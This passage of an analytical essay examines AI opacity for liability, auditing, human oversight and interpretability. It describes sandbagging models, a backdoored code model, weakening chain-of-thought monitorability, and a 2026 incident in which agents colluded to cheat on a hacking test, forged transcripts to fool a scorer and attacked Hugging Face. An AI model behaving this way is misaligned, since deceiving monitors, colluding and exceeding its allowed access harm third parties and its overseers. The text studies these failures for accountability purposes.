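attempts, which cost €21 million. That is a little over two years' worth of compensation, so the company should start trying even though it has no idea which cause is the right one. It can also restrict where people use the robot, or fit a bumper, without finding the cause at all.

Suppose instead that the system causes one €10 billion disaster every hundred years. The average cost is €100 million a year, so a repair would be well worth €21 million, but the company might wait centuries to learn which repair had worked. It may also not have €10 billion, in which case the threat of paying it would deter the company much less. The objection is therefore strong for rare disasters with unknown causes.

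This objection applies less clearly to strict liability in particular. Toyota did not learn for certain what had gone wrong in Oklahoma from the proof of defect, and a manufacturer would learn even less from a presumption of defect under Article 10. A company learns more from a finding of fault than from a finding of defect when the court can name the missing precaution, such as tighter monitoring of a test environment, but in that case a company under strict liability could have identified the same precaution itself.

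United States aviation law separates finding the cause of a crash from deciding who should pay for it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the law bars its conclusions about cause from lawsuits for damages. Families can therefore claim compensation without waiting for investigators to agree on the cause. Investigators could study AI accidents in the same way, but they would need access to the system, and they might still not find the cause if the system is opaque to all experts.

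## Audit: what inspectors can establish with each kind of access

An auditor must make claims about a model that others can rely on, whereas a court can award compensation without an explanation of what the model did. How much the auditor can claim depends on what she is allowed to inspect. Suppose a regulator sends her to find out whether the bank's loan model is unfair to people from districts with many immigrants.

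### Outputs only

With black-box access, the auditor can change the address on an application and keep everything else the same, as the applicant's own expert might. If an address in one of these districts reliably adds 0.1 to the score, she has proved that the model treats the addresses differently, and the bank can't refute this with a design document that says otherwise. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because the results come from the actual system and the method works whatever is inside it.

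An inspector can't rule out rare failures no matter how many tests the model passes, although Casper and colleagues point out that a single bad output proves a failure exists. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Nor can she take the system apart. Suppose a chatbot's model writes dangerous instructions in reply to one in ten of the worst requests, and a separate filter blocks 99% of these replies. The auditor sees a failure rate of

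0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. She would see the same rate if the model itself were that safe and had no filter. If the filter breaks down, or somebody steals the model without it, the rate goes up a hundredfold, and her results would have given no warning of this.

### Probabilities and logs

Many systems calculate more than they show. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An auditor who sees only the chosen words would need 10,000 queries, on average, to see a one-word answer with a probability of one in 10,000, but only one query if she can also see the probabilities.

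Probabilities also reveal effects that have not yet changed an outcome. Suppose a bank asks a language model to answer "approve" or "refuse" and always takes the more likely answer. For the same application, the probability of "approve" is 0.98 with one address and 0.60 with another. The output is "approve" both times, but the address could easily decide the outcome for a weaker applicant.

With access to logs, an auditor can establish what a model did and to whom, rather than what it would do now if queried. The auditor can use the bank's logs to count how many people from each district the bank refused, and to find the applications in which an officer mistyped a date. This assumes that the logs are complete and that nobody has altered them. AI agents can run commands on the computers that keep the logs, so an auditor who relies on an agent's logs is also assuming that the agent itself has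 not altered them.

### Weights and internal states

An auditor who has the weights can search for failures much more efficiently. The useful quantity is the gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, how much the output would change if that number changed slightly. She can follow it towards an input on which the model fails. Without the weights, she can estimate the gradient one number at a time:

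gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

Here f is the model, x the input, h a small amount, and eᵢ picks out the i-th number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so estimating the gradient once takes 150,529 queries. With the weights, a computer can calculate the whole gradient using about as much computation as a few runs of the model. Casper and colleagues note that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of this, and that some of the best attacks on closed models were found using an open model's weights and then tried on the closed one. Withholding a model's weights can therefore make an honest audit harder and still not stop a determined attacker.

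The auditor can also train the model further. Developers try to remove dangerous abilities before release, but training on a small number of harmful examples can bring them back. If a little extra training makes the model explain how to build a weapon, the auditor has shown that the developer suppressed the ability without removing it. This matters most if someone might steal or publish the weights.

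Access to a model's internal states can sometimes give an auditor evidence that the model doesn't do something. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. With outputs alone, an auditor could only collect conversations and look for pandering. With internal states, she could train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has said he is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can predict this, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to his politics.

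That is better evidence than many harmless conversations, though a more powerful classifier might have succeeded. A positive result would also be ambiguous. If a classifier can identify from the loan model's internal states which applicants live in immigrant districts, the model has the information but may not use it.

Even so, the auditor generally can't explain why the loan model gave a score of 0.794. Casper and colleagues hoped that a thorough understanding of a model's computations would one day let auditors rule out whole classes of failure, but they called scaling up such analysis an open problem. The weights also would not help her find a backdoor in the cases covered by the undetectability proofs.

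### Training data, design records and staff

Some faults are easier to find in the data than in the model. Casper and colleagues cite two studies that found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. The loan model's auditor might discover that the software firm trained it only on past borrowers. If banks used to turn away most applicants from certain districts, the training data would contain hardly any examples of borrowers there who repaid. She can establish this without examining the model's weights, but she has to test the model to find out whether the gap did any harm.

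Design records show what the developer knew. An auditor who reads the developer's test reports can see which problems it found, what it did about them and what it never tested, and can spend her time on the untested areas. She can't tell from the records whether the finished model does what its designers intended.

Interviews help auditors learn the reasons for decisions when nobody wrote them down, such as why the bank chose its cut-off. They establish what people say happened, and the auditor then has to compare those accounts with the records.

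### Security and trade secrets

Developers reply that wider access could leak their models to competitors or criminals. Google went further in 2021, when it was lobbying on the EU's AI Act, and claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. They take the risk of leaks seriously, and propose three ways to reduce it:

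- The auditor works through an interface that runs her analyses on the developer's computers without letting her copy the weights. In one version she develops her tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one.
- She works in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
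- Contracts and laws bind her to secrecy and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

Interfaces that hide a model's weights are hard to design because what they show can reveal the weights indirectly. Suppose an interface shows the product of a weight and the number it multiplies. If the product is 0.6 and the auditor can see elsewhere that the number was 1.5, she can work out that the weight is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. With enough such pairs, she could rebuild the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and somebody else rules on the objection.

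These proposals address the worry about leaks fairly well. Companies already trust their own staff with the same secrets, and competitors regularly recruit those staff. But a developer may also refuse an audit because it could uncover careless risk management, and an injured person's lawyer could use the report against the developer. A secure room doesn't remove that concern, so developers who volunteer for audits will probably withhold some of the most revealing records unless the law requires them to disclose them.

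### Who audits in late 2026

New York City has one of the few laws that make audits of AI compulsory. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants there has needed a bias audit by an independent auditor, no more than a year old, and has had to publish a summary. The main calculation is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

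If a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. To calculate this, the auditor needs only the tool's outputs and the applicants' sex and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that of 391 employers they had checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't see how employers use the tools, and access to the weights wouldn't show them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies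 and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

The companies that build the most capable models face no such duty under federal law. On 29 September 2026, executives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that hears from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

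In December the companies agreed to hire the external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments covers what the auditors may see. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

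The access auditors need depends on the control. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from breaking into other people's computers. An auditor can test a barrier by trying to get through it, without understanding the model. Another purpose is to monitor alignment, roughly whether a model pursues what its developers intend. Outputs may be misleading evidence of alignment, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

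The government does some testing of its own. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But in August the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting new models, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Casper and colleagues had argued that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's methods and access. If an official says that a model has passed, the public won't know what the tests required.

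### Models with planted flaws

Researchers cannot check the results of a real model's audit against a known answer, because nobody knows for certain what is wrong with the model. They therefore use auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues applied this method to hidden objectives in 2025.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors try to identify models that sandbag, meaning they do worse on a test than they could. A developer or the model itself might lower a score if a high one would bring restrictions. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and the auditing team could not reliably tell these from the others. Tests of outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Methods that examined internal states were more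 promising but also unreliable.

Further training reliably brought out the sandbagging models' full ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. A developer could still use this method to remove sandbagging without learning whether there was any, much as a bank may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it.

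Games give an auditing method a success rate, which helps to interpret a clean result. Suppose that one model in five has a certain flaw, and that auditors find it 75% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they report nothing, the probability that the model has the flaw anyway is

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 6%

If they find only 25% of such flaws in practice, it is

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16%

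Nobody knows any of these figures for a real model. The success rate in a game may be too high an estimate for real models, because players know what kind of flaw to look for and someone has defined what counts as finding it. It may also be too low, because a team that plants a flaw tries to hide it, while an accidental flaw may be easy to see.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Outside investigators had unusually full records of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

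The inspectors had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. The inspectors also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

These records were enough to establish what most of the agents did. OpenAI had set them tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and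 fail them for cheating, so they began trying to learn how to fool it. About 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

METR checked whether OpenAI had supplied all the relevant transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages, though many transcripts had small gaps.

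Some of the records were false because the agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one transcript, an agent appears to tell the computer to print "REAL" and then wait, but the computer prints "SPOOFTEST" at once. METR found such forgeries in at least 96 transcripts, all of them obvious, small-scale tests. The investigators admit that a really good forgery would leave no trace. They think it unlikely that they missed a large one, because they would then have expected to see some of middling quality as well. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on the absence of middling forgeries in what they found.

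Motive was harder to establish. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a shorter summary of the same title that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. Casper and colleagues warn that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend to be unfaithful, so the stated reason may not be the real one. But the agents' actions here were consistent with the reason they gave. Some deliberately spoiled their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others, which would make little sense if they had mainly wanted to steal solutions.

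The records do not show why the agents were so willing to help one another cheat. An OpenAI researcher said training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, which may be part of the reason. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose. METR also could not say why the agents worried about a scorer reading their actions but not about it reading their thoughts.

### What more access would have changed

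OpenAI's terms caused several of the gaps. The company limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covers the longer period. METR had not seen that report and did not check its claims.

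About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down and encrypted. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model with different instructions to see whether it still cheated, which would have been the most direct test of their account of its motives. They also could not find out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, though the answer may be in OpenAI's own systems.

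OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their wording. Readers who commented on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to the narrow scope, and one denied that the work was independent at all. METR disclosed the terms and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so that denial goes too far, but investigators who need an invitation to the next incident are in a weaker position than an accident investigator with legal powers.

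The amount of material would have been a problem whatever access inspectors had. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At three million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts contain roughly three billion words, which would take one person about a hundred years to read full time. A hundred people could read them in a year. Nobody is likely to pay for that, but because it is possible, the volume alone does not make the incident absolutely opaque.

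METR instead gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and its accounts often favored the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. Using models from another company might have reduced this risk, but it would have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

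The agents' computers erased parts of the transcripts when they reset, so some evidence no longer exists. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

It is less certain whether anyone could have traced the agents' behaviour back to their training. With the weights, the training data and a working copy of the model, investigators could have retrained it without the lessons in collaboration and observed what changed. Retraining a model of that size might cost many millions of dollars. If the retrained model behaved differently, that would show that the lessons mattered, but not how they led to a readiness to attack another company.

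## Oversight: what a supervisor must know in time to act

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR published its account of the attack in late August. That was quick for an investigation, but much too late to help anyone stop the agents, because a supervisor has to decide while the system is still running.

### Knowing by a deadline

Humphreys defined opacity at a time t. In liability and audit it seldom matters much which time one picks, because an answer in June is about as useful as one in May. For oversight, the time that matters is T, the last moment at which stepping in would still help. A process is opaque to a supervisor X in the relevant sense if

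∃i [R(i) ∧ ¬K(X, i, T)]

In words, at time T she still doesn't know at least one thing relevant to whether she should step in. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, gives a version of the definition that includes the deadline, on which a process is opaque when the decision-maker or responsible person cannot survey its steps in a timely manner.

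Expertise helps a supervisor less when there is little time to act. If reconstructing a decision takes a month, the developer's best engineer is hardly better off than a loan officer when both have one minute. Absolute opacity is defined as opacity that remains even after ample time, so a system can lack it and still be opaque to everyone who could intervene. Wood and Rebera mention high-frequency trading, where no human is fast enough to step in.

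A supervisor can often manage with less knowledge than an investigator, because she needs to know whether to step in, not necessarily why the system went wrong. In another of Wood and Rebera's examples, an opaque program flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. He makes this decision without knowing anything about the program's weights.

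According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, catching an error depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. All three conditions hold for the person watching the video. The first may not hold for a loan officer looking at a score of 0.794, since a wrong score looks just like a right one.

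How long a supervisor has to act depends on her role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between people in the loop, who approve each decision; people on the loop, who step in when something unusual happens; and people over the loop, who set objectives and review overall results. At the bank, an officer in the loop might have five minutes per applicant, while a committee over the loop might have three months to study refusal rates. The committee has time for a proper analysis, but by then the bank has turned applicants away.

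### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules on informing deployers and on human oversight. Both apply to high-risk systems such as the bank's loan model.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm.

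Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, overrule that output, and stop the system. She should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. The National Law Review reported both new dates in July.

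Article 13 assumes relative opacity, meaning that the developer knows things the deployer doesn't and can write them down. A developer could comply even if no expert can explain the model's individual scores, as long as "interpret" means something modest, such as knowing how often past borrowers with similar scores failed to repay. The wording supports this reading, because the instructions have to describe the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable".

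Article 14 assumes that training and good tools can remove a system's relative opacity to the supervisor in time for her to act. She doesn't have to understand the model's weights, but Article 14 relies on errors leaving some sign she can notice, and an absolutely opaque model may give none.

It is also sometimes unclear what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and asks whether an overseer at a company that uses a hiring system is bound by the developer's interpretation of fairness. If she isn't, she cannot learn from the developer's instructions which recommendations to overrule.

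### Whether supervisors catch errors

The most relevant experiment for the loan example comes from the European Commission's research centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) measured the effort and trustworthiness of about 500 people in a laboratory. They used the data to train one recommendation system for accuracy and another for fairness across gender and nationality. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, with or without a recommendation.

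The professionals followed the discriminatory system, which favoured men and Germans, as readily as the fair one, and it pushed their choices against women and Italians. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still affected by their own prejudices. In interviews, participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.

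Lack of time or skill probably doesn't explain much of this. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and a single recommendation may show no trace of it. Suppose a loan model refuses 30% of applicants from immigrant districts and 20% of equally good applicants from elsewhere. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, someone would need about

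(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

applications from each group. An officer who sees five applicants a week from immigrant districts would need more than a year, even if she kept perfect records. An analyst with the bank's logs could do it in an afternoon.

In other experiments, supervisors had the evidence in front of them and still missed the error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience helped a lot, but it did not stop experts from following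 bad advice about images they could see. A tool that was wrong this often would be unusual in practice, so the figures don't show how often real patients get wrong readings.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows more exactly where supervision fails. In the study, 36 programmers each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied checks but broke one of the stated requirements. One program, for instance, was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have noticed that the balance wasn't zero.

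The 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results ended as follows.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for some other problem | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

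In 34 of the 43 failures, then, the participant never produced a result that could have exposed the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants could take as long as they liked, but they spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they caught it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures.

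When a supplied check failed visibly, participants readily saw that something was wrong. This made them more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this is weak evidence.

More information about what an agent did doesn't necessarily help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, but the basket contained two. Full logs were too long to read comfortably, and summaries could hide mistakes in individual steps.

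Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable.

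These results come from small or simulated tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI in real settings. People may be more careful when their jobs depend on it, or less careful after a long run of correct answers.

Real deployments depend heavily on such supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points but which needed different amounts of human review. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At five minutes a review, that is about 33 hours per thousand tasks for the first and 25 for the second.

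### Written reasoning as a partial window

A language model's chain of thought can give supervisors something to check before the model acts. It is usually in ordinary language, so a bank manager can read it as well as an engineer can. A commenter on Schliesser's post describes a model that was supposed to screen texts for sexual content but passed some stories about attraction between characters. Its written reasoning showed that it had understood the stories but let them through because the instructions mentioned only explicit sex. Whoever wrote the instructions could fix them without knowing anything about neural networks.

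A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are old now, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. The reasoning probably reveals more when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor this reasoning alongside other safeguards, but warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

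In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. One measure is the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

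Recent models are also better at controlling what they write when told to. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described the lack of such control as reassuring. The institute tested this control only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models exercise it in ordinary use.

Wang and colleagues studied the causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models reason better without writing when their underlying language model has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the N words that actually occur in a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

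perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, and if the probability is 0.2, the perplexity is 5. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect as lower perplexity. A model can gain more control over its written reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or through training on text that other models wrote. Developers do most of these things to make models more capable, so the window is likely to narrow further unless they work to keep it open.

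Further training might make a model's reasoning more informative to supervisors. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and all three improved. But text can predict an answer well without being the reason for it, so supervisors would still need to compare the reasoning with what the model does.

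Time limits how much of a model's chain of thought a supervisor can read. A chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of words, and 30,000 words take about two hours to read. Developers therefore commonly have another AI model read it and raise an alarm if it finds a problem. The supervisor then depends on the second model's judgement, which may be just as opaque to her. If she used readings of the model's internal states instead, she would depend on specialists.

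### Fitting oversight to each person's role

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, think that full transparency is the wrong goal, since nobody could use all the information. They distinguish accidental opacity, which comes from things like secrecy and poor documentation, from "per se" opacity, which comes from the complexity of the model. Their framework, LoBOX, has three stages:

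1. Reduce accidental opacity through clearer design and documentation.
2. Keep the remaining opacity within bounds by using tools that approximate how the model decides, and by restricting where people may use it.
3. Where understanding runs out, rely on institutions such as external audits, appeals and human overseers with the power to intervene.

Each person gets the information that suits their role. In one example, an opaque model helps radiologists find abnormalities in chest X-rays. Engineers monitor the model for changes in its behaviour, and the hospital restricts its use without a doctor. Patients get a plain-language explanation and can ask to see a human expert.

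This division of labour fits the evidence on supervisors quite well. The analysts need the refusal rates, while a loan officer would probably gain more from clear permission to overrule the model and a list of situations where it is unreliable than from seeing its weights.

Some critics object that people have a moral right to an explanation and that opacity undermines their autonomy. Herrera and Calderón reply that the ability to challenge a decision is what matters. But people often need some of the missing knowledge to challenge a decision, as Glenn Rodríguez found when he disputed his COMPAS score.

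A more practical objection is that the framework gives developers an excuse. A company that would rather not document its model can call the resulting opacity "per se", and outsiders without access cannot easily disprove this. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of scrutability. On that view, developers should have to justify the narrowing of written reasoning, and supervisors should not simply adapt to it.

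The third stage is also weaker than it looks, because it relies partly on human overseers, who often miss errors. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human does not by itself produce better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a bad case in which an organisation makes a manager responsible for a system that the manager does not understand and cannot change.

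Herrera and Calderón put reducing accidental opacity first, so a company that skipped this stage would be misusing their framework. A regulator could make misuse harder by requiring the company to show that better records, wider disclosure and current research tools had all failed to remove the opacity. It could also ask for evidence that the supervisors catch planted errors in the time they normally have. If they don't, the company may be able to give them more time. A bank could hold every refusal for a day while an analyst looks at the unusual ones, with little inconvenience to most applicants. A high-frequency trading firm can't wait that long, so it has to rely on limits set before trading starts.

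## Whether interpretability research makes models clearer to experts

A regulator who asks a company to show that current research tools can't explain its model needs to know what those tools can do. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this.

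### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's internal states contain a particular piece of information. Suppose the firm that built the bank's loan model wants to know whether the model has worked out which applicants live in districts with many immigrants. Its engineers run a few thousand past applications through the model, record the numbers that one layer sends on, and mark which applicants lived in such districts. Then they look for weights that separate the two groups. If the layer had only two units, with outputs h₁ and h₂, the probe might be

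2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

where a positive result means "immigrant district". If the refused applicant's internal state is (0.9, 0.4), the result is 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the probe places her old address in such a district. If it also does well on applications that the engineers had set aside, the layer contains the information.

To find out whether the model also uses it, the engineers can remove the information and let the network finish its calculation. They subtract from h = (0.9, 0.4) the part that points in the probe's direction, w = (2, −1):

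h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w = (0.9, 0.4) − (1.4 / 5)(2, −1) = (0.34, 0.68)

Here w · h is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 = 1.4. After the same subtraction, the probe returns −0.5 for every applicant, so its output no longer distinguishes the districts. If the applicant's score drops from 0.794 to 0.6, her district was probably counting against her. The engineers can't be certain, because the same direction may also encode other information, such as income.

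Probes can work very well. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on 4,046 examples to recognise harmful requests to a language model. The probes made hardly any mistakes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some disguised with tricks that the training examples did not include. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. But given one prompt that triggered it and one that did not, a probe could identify the one that did more than 99% of the time.

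Researchers can probe a model only for properties they have thought of and collected labelled examples for. For example, a probe for immigrant districts won't reveal that the model penalises foreign qualifications.

### Sparse autoencoders

Engineers who don't know what to look for could start by asking what each unit responds to. Usually this doesn't help, because a single unit responds to many unrelated things. The common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It learns a long list of features, each with a fixed direction d, and rebuilds every internal state from a few of them:

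h ≈ ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The a's are the strengths of the features, and most of them are zero for any one input. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second penalises using many features or strong ones, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

For example, a layer might have two units and three features: "recent move" with direction (1, 0), "low income" with (0, 1), and "student" with (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the state (1.2, 1.6) exactly, either as 1.2 times "recent move" plus 1.6 times "low income" or as 2 times "student". The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours "student".

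Training favours the shorter description whether or not the loan model relies on any such concept. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training doesn't reward features for being understandable either. People or language models have to name the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly, and a name may describe only something that tends to accompany what the feature responds to.

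Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice, so they compared them with ordinary probes on the harmful requests. They expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to cope better with new tricks. It coped worse:

- A single feature couldn't even separate the training examples.
- About 20 features together did well on familiar kinds of request and distinctly worse on new ones.
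- Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.
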